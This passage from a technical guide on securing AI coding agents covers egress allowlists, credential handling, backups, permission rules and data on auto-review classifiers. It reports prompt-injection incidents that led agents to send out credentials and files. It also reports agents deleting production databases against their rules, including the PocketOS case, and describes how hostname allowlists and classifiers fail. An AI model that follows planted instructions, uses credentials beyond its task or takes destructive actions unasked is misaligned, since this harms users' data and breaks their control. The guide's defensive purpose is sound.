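Two easily confused settings control this. `network_access` gives commands access to the network, and `network_proxy` applies the rules to that access. If only `network_access` is on, commands can connect anywhere. A developer who turns on only that setting to get `npm install` working removes the egress control without seeing an error.

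### What a hostname leaves unknown

Claude Code's built-in proxy can read which host a command names, but not what the command sends. It therefore can't distinguish downloading a package from uploading a table of customer records to the same host, except by the amount of data sent in each direction.

The hostname also comes from the program inside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that because its proxy relies on this name, code in the sandbox may still reach hosts outside the allowlist. E2B's *internet access* describes hosted sandboxes that reduce this risk by reading the name from the request and connecting to that domain themselves, whatever address the program chose. Codex refuses a hostname if the lookup fails or returns a non-public address. OpenAI calls this check best-effort because the lookup result can change afterwards, and it advises teams that expect hostile name servers to add a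 control at a lower layer, such as a firewall.

The proxy can apply much more specific rules if it inspects encrypted traffic. It impersonates the registry to the installer, using a certificate it generates, then decrypts each request, checks it, and encrypts it again for the real registry. It can then permit downloads and refuse uploads, or accept requests only from the team's own account.

The installer will reject the substitute certificate unless somebody configures it to trust the proxy. Language runtimes often keep their own lists of trusted certificates, so a developer may have to repeat this for Node.js, Python and Java. Programs that accept only one particular certificate stop working. The proxy also handles every password and token in readable form, which makes it a far more attractive target than a proxy that only passes along encrypted data. It still can't detect every leak, because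 even a download request can carry data in its address.

Claude Code supports traffic inspection through a proxy the organisation supplies. Codex has inspection built in, but *network proxy* lists it as off by default. For the team of 20, a short allowlist is probably the better first step. Inspection becomes worthwhile when the agents need a service that can also receive uploads from strangers, as Anthropic discovered with its own service.

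### Everything an allowed domain can do

Anthropic's containment article describes two failures that model-level checks or a destination list didn't prevent. In the first, the February 2026 exercise, Claude followed an instruction the user had unknowingly supplied and sent out cloud credentials. Anthropic notes that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

Its remedy is to block the outgoing request whatever the reason for it, and to keep the credentials folder unreadable. Either measure would have stopped those runs. With both in place, a single forgotten folder or overly permissive network rule doesn't expose the credentials.

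The second failure happened in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Instructions planted in a file led Claude to send files from the user's workspace to an outsider's account on Anthropic's service. Cowork needs that service to run, so the service's domain was on the allowlist, and the proxy correctly let the traffic through.

Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permitting everything the domain can do, for any account the domain accepts. It had previously thought of the entries as safe destinations. Permission to contact Anthropic's service for model responses had also allowed file uploads to a stranger's account.

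Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that inspects traffic to its service and passes only requests carrying the session's own token. The proxy runs inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Anthropic adds that the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed, while the hypervisor and other established isolation software held up. This is a reason for teams to be cautious about writing their own proxy.

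The same reasoning applies to the team's hosting service. An agent allowed to contact `github.com` to fetch a library can also reach every other repository there, and an outsider could get it to send data to one of them. Anthropic gives `github.com` as an example of a domain too broad to allow lightly. Package registries have the same weakness because people can publish packages there as well as download them. A team can reduce this risk with an internal mirror, a server that holds copies of approved packages and only allows downloads.

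### Keeping credentials away from the agent

Agents can find credentials in many places besides password files. According to the tutorial *Claude Code Sandboxing*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit the developer's environment variables, including any access tokens. Hiding the home directory doesn't remove these variables. To see what an agent inherits, a developer can have it run `env | cut -d= -f1`, which lists the variables' names. Plain `env` would also print their values and send them to the model.

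Secrets are safer in a system keychain than in a text file. The keychain is the operating system's encrypted password store, and programs have to request each entry. OpenAI's own deployment keeps Codex's login and its credentials for MCP servers there. Searching through files won't reveal these secrets, but a command running as the developer may be able to request them from the keychain, so the sandbox has to block those requests too. Claude Cowork goes further and keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine receives a single-session token with fewer rights, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login.

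A proxy can also hold the secret, replacing a placeholder in the command's request with the real key on the way out. Docker Sandboxes, which run each agent in a small virtual machine, do this with a proxy on the host (Bisi, 2026, *Docker Sandboxes Kits*). Claude Code's `sandbox.credentials` setting can either block a credential or mask it in the same way. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes "network secrets" that cloud sessions can use without reading them.

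This arrangement prevents theft of the key, but the agent can still do whatever the key permits for as long as the proxy adds it to requests. If the key permits deleting the production database, the agent can do so during the session just as easily as if the key were in a text file.

Codex cloud runs Codex in containers at OpenAI. During set-up, the container has network access and can use secrets, for example to download private packages. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless somebody enables internet access. The team still has to check its set-up script, since a script that copies a token into a configuration file could leave that copy behind. These rules date from June. In October, Tailscale, which makes software for private networks, reported that Codex cloud could join such a network, so a team that uses this feature also has to consider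 the agent's access to internal services.

Any credential the agent needs should have a narrow scope, to limit what it can be used for, and expire quickly, to limit how long a stolen copy is useful. In October 2026, an attacker broke into Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the attacker decrypted customers' stored variables in up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Such variables often contain database passwords and cloud keys. Unlike a permanent password, a token that expired after an hour would soon have stopped working even if its owner had not replaced it.

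Creating a new credential doesn't always revoke the old one. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, warns users of Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, that creating a new connection string doesn't disable the previous one. The team should find out how to revoke each credential before it needs to do so urgently.

For databases, the most useful restriction is a read-only role, an account that can query tables but not change them. The database enforces this whatever command the agent runs. Anthropic considers read-only agents suitable for far wider use than agents that can write to production. But some providers don't offer read-only roles, and in October Datta wrote that a Prisma Postgres credential always gives full access to the whole database. A read-only role also doesn't keep data confidential. If the team's agents need only the structure of the production tables, an empty copy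 is safer than a role that can read every customer's address.

The safest arrangement is to keep production in a separate account with its own logins, so that testing credentials don't work there. Some hosting services allow weaker separation within one account. On Railway, for example, an administrator can mark the production environment as restricted. Ordinary members can still release new code by pushing to the repository, but they can't view the environment's variables, so agents using their access can't read passwords stored there.

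### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.

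The agent found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production database and the backups stored with it were gone.

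Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unasked. The agent wrote afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible, but a model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

On the Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and confirmation emails, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Railway then recovered the newer data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, an ABC News report (Leib, 2026), quotes Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's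 entire database* describes the restored data as apparently complete.

Later retellings differ on basic facts. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) writes that the agent found an Amazon cloud key and then tracked down the backups separately. Crane and Railway, who were directly involved, both describe a Railway token and a single request. The difference affects what lessons to draw from the case, because in Crane and Railway's version the agent never had to look for the backups.

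Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited at all. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway's token page didn't make these options clear.

However, narrowing that token might not have been enough. The limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, not which operations it can perform. If Crane needed the token to change the live service's domains, even the narrowest suitable one would have worked in production, and might also have been able to delete storage there.

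The one limit that would have stopped the deletion was keeping every credential with power over production out of the agent's reach. The agent could have had its own token for staging, while the domain token stayed in a keychain or on a machine without agents. It could then have made the same mistaken decision without being able to carry it out on production.

Other safeguards would have been less certain. An egress allowlist would have helped only if it excluded Railway, and an agent working on a system hosted there may well have needed access. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. This would have worked, but only Railway could have added it. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, but goes too far in concluding that an agent can't go rogue there. A token that lasts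 an hour leaves enough time for a nine-second deletion if one of the tools allows it.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that a developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal project's production database, so the agent didn't need to search for a token. In July 2026, while comparing two versions of the database's structure, the agent gave a tool the production address where the tool expected a disposable database. The tool emptied the database as designed, affecting all 22 tables. Backups and other sources saved much of the content, but the developer had to rebuild parts of the site. With a read-only role, the tool would have failed with an error message.

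### Backups beyond the agent's credentials

PocketOS's own backups failed because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so the token that could delete the data could delete them too. The company recovered its data from a second set of disaster backups that Railway holds at another site for every customer. Crane couldn't find out for more than 30 hours whether such a recovery was possible.

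Moving the backups elsewhere helps only if the new location requires a different credential. In the Railway support thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, one user suggests storing them in a Railway bucket, a container for files, but adds that deleting the whole project would also delete the bucket. Railway says there that it is separating backups from volumes so that one deletion can't remove both.

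The team of 20 should keep its production backups in a separate cloud account whose login is not stored on any developer's laptop. The backup job needs permission to add new backups, but not to delete or overwrite old ones. Two people could hold the deletion rights. Somebody also has to restore a backup into an empty database from time to time, because a backup job can run on schedule and still produce unusable files.

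Delayed deletion gives the team a faster way to recover data. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has kept volumes deleted through its API recoverable for 48 hours, as it already did for volumes deleted through its website. This is enough when someone notices the deletion at once. But if an agent deletes a little-used volume on a Friday afternoon, the period ends on Sunday afternoon, before anyone is back at work. The team therefore needs to keep its separate backups for weeks.

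### What the dependency upgrade needs

The upgrade needs little access. The table lists what the team would allow for each part of the task, assuming the new library is public.

| Part of the task | Network access for the agent's commands | Credential | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the library | The package registry, or an internal mirror | None | The installation fails without it, and public packages need no login |
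| Read the upgrade guide | None; the harness's web tool may open the library's documentation site | None | The agent needs the text, but its commands don't need to contact the site |
| Run the tests | The test database's exact address | An account that exists only on the test database | The records are invented, so even full rights there do little harm |
| Commit the changes | None | None | Git records a commit locally |
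| Push the branch | None; the developer pushes | The developer's own, outside the sandbox | The hosting service is a broad domain, and one push by hand takes seconds |
| Contact the model | None; the harness connects from outside the sandbox | The harness's login, in the keychain | The agent's commands never call the model themselves |
| Use the production database | None | None | The upgrade changes code, and production gets it only after review and release |

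To download a private library, an agent needs no more than a read-only token for that package. A team that wants its agents to push branches could give each one a token that covers a single repository and expires the same day. Automated build jobs have their own credentials, which need the same scrutiny.

In Codex's configuration as of June 2026, the network part looks like this:

```toml
[sandbox_workspace_write]
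network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "registry.npmjs.org" = "allow", "10.0.4.12" = "allow" }
```

- `network_access = true` lets sandboxed commands use the network.
- `enabled = true` makes the proxy's rules apply to that access.
- `"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"` permits the package registry and none of its subdomains.
- `"10.0.4.12" = "allow"` permits the test database, whose private address here is invented. The team has to use the address because Codex would block a hostname that leads to it.

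Even with the last rule, the tests may not run if the database driver ignores the proxy. The team can keep the tests in the sandbox by running a disposable test database in the same container or virtual machine, so the connection never leaves it. The team can then remove the database's address from the allowlist.

Some packages download an extra file from another host during installation. The proxy blocks the request and the installation fails, often with a vague network error. The developer should look up the blocked host in the proxy's log and decide whether the package needs it, instead of allowing every host with `*` to make the error go away. Claude Code's cloud sessions avoid some of this work by allowing package registries and a list of other domains from the start. Because that list serves every kind of project, it is bound to include domains this upgrade doesn't need.

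Teams can check that the rules are active from inside the sandbox, where a request to the registry should succeed and a request to `example.com` should fail. If both succeed in Codex, somebody probably turned on network access without the proxy.

Codex can also send a central log a record of each request the proxy allows or denies, though this export is off by default. OpenAI uses these records to see how often the network rules interrupt its staff and where the rules need adjusting. A denied request to an unfamiliar host during an upgrade is worth checking even though no data left the sandbox, because a package or the agent tried to contact a host the task didn't require.

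## Deciding which actions need approval

A sandbox and an egress allowlist limit what a command can reach, but a command can stay within those limits and still be a mistake. An agent that is allowed to push branches can use the same token to delete a colleague's branch, and one that can edit the workspace can discard a day of uncommitted work. A permission policy deals with such actions one at a time.

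### The order of the rules

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. A deny rule refuses a matching call, an ask rule prompts the developer, and an allow rule lets the call run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow rule gets no priority over a broad one, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule.

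Suppose the agent does the dependency upgrade on a branch called `upgrade-db`, and the team's settings contain these rules:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(git push --force *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(git push origin upgrade-db)"]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, and `*` stands for any text. A force push replaces the history of a shared branch instead of adding to it.

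| Command | Rules it matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Allow | Runs |
| `git push origin upgrade-db` | Ask and allow | Prompts the developer |
| `git push --force origin upgrade-db` | Deny and ask | Claude Code refuses it |
| `npm test && git push origin upgrade-db` | Allow for the tests, ask and allow for the push | Prompts the developer |
| `npm install pg@9` | None | Depends on the permission mode |

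Whoever wrote the last rule probably didn't intend the result in the second row, where the broader ask rule cancels that allow rule. Other harnesses use a different order. Docker's agent checks deny rules, then allow rules, and only then whether to ask, so the same push would run without a prompt. A team that uses several harnesses can't simply copy its rules from one to another.

As the fourth row shows, Claude Code splits combined commands and checks each part, so permission to run the tests doesn't extend to whatever command follows. It also checks the command inside a few wrappers, such as `timeout`, which runs another command with a time limit. It doesn't do this for `npx` or `docker exec`, which also run other commands, so a rule that allows `docker exec *` allows every command inside the container.

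The harness enforces these permission rules whatever the model decides. An instruction in `CLAUDE.md`, the file of project notes that Claude Code gives the model, only influences what the model attempts. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) calls such an instruction a preference and a permission rule a control. PocketOS had only an instruction, and its agent ran a destructive command anyway.

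Permission rules match the text of a command. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the usual form of a command but isn't a security boundary around the program, because a command written differently can run the same program without matching the rule. Restrictions enforced by the kernel apply however the command is written.

Some mistakes in permission rules cause no visible failure. Claude Code accepts a rule such as `Write(docs/**)` but never applies it to file edits, because it checks those against `Edit` rules. It also ignores `.claudeignore` files, which some projects add to hide secrets. The `/permissions` command lists every active rule and the file it came from, but the only way to find out whether a deny rule works is to have the agent try the action on something disposable.

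### A narrow rule and one that allows everything

Most allow rules begin with an approval prompt. For example, when the agent tries to run the tests, the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". Claude Code saves the rule in the repository's local settings, where it applies to every later session in that repository.

This rule is fairly narrow because Claude Code compares everything before the `*` exactly. The agent can add options to `npm test` but can't use the rule to publish a package or delete a directory. However, `npm test` runs whatever script the project defines under that name, and the agent can edit that script, so the sandbox has to limit what the script does.

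Suppose the agent wants to run `node scripts/check-schema.js`, a harmless script that compares two lists of columns, and the developer adds the rule `Bash(node *)` to avoid further prompts. Node.js is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives from a file or the command line, so the rule also allows scripts that delete the home directory or connect to the production database. The narrower rule `Bash(node scripts/check-schema.js)` would have avoided further prompts for this script, though the agent could still edit the file.

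Many developers have rules like this. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node.js. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule, but either way, at least about half of the rule-writers had in effect turned off prompts for shell commands. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python".

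OpenAI's deployment rules are a better model. One rule lets Codex run `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which display proposed changes on GitHub, but doesn't cover the command that merges them. Another allows the `get`, `describe` and `logs` commands of `kubectl`, a program that manages clusters of containers, but not its commands for changing or deleting anything. The rules need to be narrow because Codex runs commands that match them outside the sandbox without asking.

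### What people do with prompts

Anthropic's earlier data showed that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them, may explain these rates, but the rates alone don't prove it because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. This isn't conclusive either, since a plan can be unsatisfactory without being dangerous, but it does show that people readily refuse when asked about the work as a whole.

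Many developers avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. This works only if the developer is watching and has time to interrupt the agent before it does damage, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

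One remedy is to ask for approval less often. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox, prompts fell by 84%, because commands that stay inside it can run without approval. The team of 20 therefore has a good reason to set up the sandbox before writing a long list of allow rules, since it removes most of the prompts that tempt developers to write rules like `node *`.

### The study with 1,053 testers

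The most direct evidence on whether people read permission prompts comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned and published in August. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what it called a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

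The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding a human check after the automatic one would have blocked very few more.

Testers also rejected a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

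The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with nothing they cared about on the machine, and some may have reasonably assumed that no command could do lasting damage there. A developer who sees a command that would delete their own repository has more reason to stop. Paid testers may also have felt pressure to finish. The 13.6% is therefore likely too low for developers working on their own code, though nobody has measured by how much. The artificial environment explains the decline over a session less well, since it stayed the same throughout.

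The 89% figure needs a similar correction because the substituted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action usually resembles normal work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a production-level harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison involves real projects, but developers chose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may well do so because their work is riskier.

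### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sends only some actions to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order as of November 2026, leaving aside a few exceptions:

1. Claude Code applies the deny, ask and allow rules. It suspends allow rules that would permit arbitrary code, such as `Bash(node *)`, and restores them when the developer leaves auto mode.

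2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the working directory. Edits to protected paths, such as `.git` and shell start-up files, go to the classifier.

3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually tries a safer route. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer.

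The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage, which is fast and uses little compute. If it flags an action, the second stage runs the classifier again on the same material with an instruction to reason before deciding, which clears most of the false alarms.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It withholds the agent's explanations, which might bias the classifier toward approval, and tool output, where planted instructions are most likely to appear. Anthropic has since added the contents of `CLAUDE.md` and, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, a summary of what would be lost.

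Without tool output, the classifier can miss a dangerous command. Suppose the upgrade requires a change to the structure of the test database, and the agent takes a database address from a configuration file. If the address belongs to production, the classifier receives the command but not the file. It blocks production migrations by default, but it may not identify this as one, because an address such as `10.0.4.30` doesn't show which database it belongs to. The team can reduce this risk by naming its sensitive systems in the `autoMode` settings. Without such entries, Anthropic says, the classifier trusts only the working directory and the repository's existing remotes, which are the copies Git is set up to exchange commits with.

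The built-in rules change, and sometimes they allow more than before. Anthropic's original description of auto mode listed pushing directly to the main branch as a blocked action. By November 2026, the classifier allowed pushes to any branch of the current repository, including the main one, unless the branch's name marked it as a deployment target or the content broke another rule. A team that wants a person to approve each push has to add an ask rule, which prompts the developer even in auto mode.

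Developers can also state limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until they lift the restriction. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the restriction disappears if this removes the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for limits that have to last.

### How often the classifier is wrong

The miss rate of a check like this is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Anthropic measured both rates on three sets of actions when it introduced auto mode.

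| Set of actions | Number | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 8.5% falsely blocked | 0.4% falsely blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removes about 19 in 20 false blocks, but it also lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this because a check that stopped one harmless action in twelve would lead people to bypass prompts again.

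The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, about 9 of which got through, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change). The agent decides to force-push, which replaces the branch's history, and the classifier treats the request as consent even though the user never mentioned replacing history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

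In later tests of newer versions of the classifier, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in recordings of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Because the attacks were deliberately malicious, the results provide little evidence about how it handles honest misunderstandings of what a user has approved.

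### The stress test with 128 ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested those misunderstandings in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and got a far worse result. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, wrote 128 requests for routine operations work: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many objects they might cover, and whether the objects belonged to a development or production system.

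For instance, a user asks the agent to cancel stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers. Some of the jobs belong to the user and others to coworkers, and an answer key lists which the agent may cancel. Ji and colleagues ran every request once in a container, using Claude Code in auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and checked each action that changed something against the key.

The agent attempted 253 such actions, of which 142 affected something outside the permitted set. Auto mode let 115 of these 142 through, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 20% of the permitted actions. The agent safely completed 29.7% of tasks with no check and only slightly more, 32.8%, with auto mode.

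File edits explain part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. When the expected command-line tool was missing, the agent often edited the file that recorded the jobs or the stored objects, which had the same effect in the test environment. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project, so all 51 harmful edits went through. If other systems automatically apply configuration from a team's repository, an edit to that configuration can be as serious as a command.

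But leaving out those edits lowers the miss rate only to 70% (64 of 91), and the classifier also blocked 32% of the permitted actions it checked. The choice of tasks must explain most of the gap. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work in which the agent happened to go too far. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets with nearly identical names side by side, and they write that their figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

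Another problem is that the answer key is rarely a mechanical application of what each request says, although Ji and colleagues describe it that way. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark in November and reported the results in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They recorded 143 out-of-scope actions, and 132 of them broke a rule that no classifier could have applied, because it appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. One such rule was that the user may delete only their own files.

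With the original requests, Claude Code's checker missed 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 93%, and the checker in Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, missed 80%. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent attempted only 24 out-of-scope actions. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted those 24 actions, the number of misses changed from 13 to 10 and then to 16.

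They then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent may delete only development files that belong to a certain user and component. On the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell to 8%, Qwen Code's to 20%, and Codex's to between 20% and 26%, and false blocks also fell. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the added sentence, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

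Switching to a stronger checker did much less. Misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. With this checker, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks.

The table collects the results for Claude Code.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
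|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4%, on separate real traffic |
| Anthropic, commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, without file edits | 91 | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, with limits stated | 24 | 8% | 2% |

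The sentences that Yang and colleagues added came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a developer's instructions seldom are. Still, it seems sound to spell out what the agent may do. "Delete only local branches that I created and that are already merged" takes ten seconds longer to write than "Clean up the old branches", but neither the agent nor the checker has to guess which branches the developer means. The team can put limits that always apply in `CLAUDE.md`, which both the agent and the classifier read. For example, the team can write there that agents may change only the test database, and should include its address.

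### Codex's Auto-review and the prompt-injection test

Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, but it checks a different set of actions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when Codex needs to cross the boundary of its sandbox, a second agent handles the approvals that would otherwise go to the developer. Actions that stay inside the sandbox run without review, whereas Claude Code's classifier can also review commands that never leave the workspace.

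The reviewer rates each request for risk and for how clearly the user authorised it. As OpenAI documented in June, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead where the policy allows them. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation, and the reviewer always refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. The reviewer looks particularly for secrets going to untrusted destinations, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and irreversible destructive actions.

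OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. People approve Claude Code's prompts at a similar rate. Both rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests were dangerous.

Yang and colleagues found that, even with the limits stated, the reviewer sometimes identified an action as unauthorised by the user but approved it anyway, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. In one run, it did this with 16 of 30 medium-risk actions but blocked all 46 high-risk ones. Colleagues may not agree that an effect is small if, for example, the agent cancels one of their jobs.

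Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tested how well the two products resisted prompt injection in July 2026. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In every scenario, a web page or tool result contained instructions to do something harmful, such as sending out private data. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Product and model | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
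|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 attempts |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so this test provides little evidence of how much the classifier adds. Switching Codex from full access to Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. But full access also removes the sandbox, so some of that reduction may come from the sandbox rather than the reviewer.

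Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so its tests left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Ten repetitions of a scenario test only one attack, so the relevant count is 72 scenarios. With no successes among them, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, wanted more independent confirmation and suggested considering malicious third-party packages as another route of attack, which is a risk for the dependency upgrade.

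### Defaults in November 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a preview. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before every file edit and shell command by default. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code.

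The exceptions can leave members of one team with different safeguards:

- A developer who set another default earlier usually keeps it, including the mode that bypasses prompts.
- A session with a model that doesn't support auto mode starts in manual mode.
- An unattended run, which a script starts with `claude -p`, begins in manual mode since version 2.1.302. Nobody is there to answer a prompt, so Claude Code refuses any call that needs one.
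- A repository's settings can't switch a developer to auto mode or to the bypass mode, which prevents a downloaded project from removing the prompts.

The status bar shows the current mode, so each of the 20 developers can check it at the start of a session. An administrator can also lock the mode for everyone.

For unattended jobs, such as automated builds, Claude Code has a mode called `dontAsk` that refuses every call that would otherwise prompt for approval. The job can do only what it could do without approval in manual mode, plus whatever the allow rules permit. If an allow rule is missing, Claude Code refuses the call without waiting for an answer, so somebody should check afterwards that the job did everything it was meant to.

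In OpenAI's documentation from June, Codex sent approval requests to the developer by default. Auto-review was off until somebody set `approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"`.

### Ten thousand actions

Suppose auto mode checks 10,000 actions by the team's agents, and 20 of those actions are overeager. The 20 is an assumption, because nobody has published the rate of overeager actions in ordinary team work.

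With Anthropic's miss rate of 17%, the classifier lets through about 3 of the 20 overeager actions (20 × 0.17 = 3.4). With a false-block rate of 0.4%, it also blocks about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions (9,980 × 0.004 ≈ 40). Roughly 70% of the 57 or so blocked actions are therefore harmless, despite the low false-block rate, because harmless actions outnumber overeager ones by 499 to 1. Developers who review the blocked actions will mostly find classifier mistakes, and they may get into the habit of approving everything.

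Most false blocks only lead to a retry, since the agent finds another way. Gusto, a payroll software company, told Anthropic that about 10% of its sessions include at least one block.

The estimate of 3 depends heavily on the miss rate. Anthropic's confidence interval gives a range of about 2 to 6. If the team's requests were as ambiguous as those in the stress test, the 70% miss rate would let through 14 of the 20. Even at 17%, the chance that at least one gets through is about 98% if misses are independent. The team should plan for some misses and consider what damage they could do. Git can undo three unwanted changes to source code, but one unwanted migration of the production database could destroy customer records.

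Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. The team could use ask rules for the few commands that affect other people, such as pushing to a shared branch or changing a database's structure, and leave the rest to the classifier. A developer who gets two prompts a day is more likely to read them than one who gets fifty. But even early in a session, the testers caught only about one dangerous command in six, so a prompt shouldn't be the only safeguard for production. For the upgrade, the developer could also ask Claude for a plan and check which database the plan would change before Claude proposes any commands.

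## Choosing a local sandbox, a container or a virtual machine

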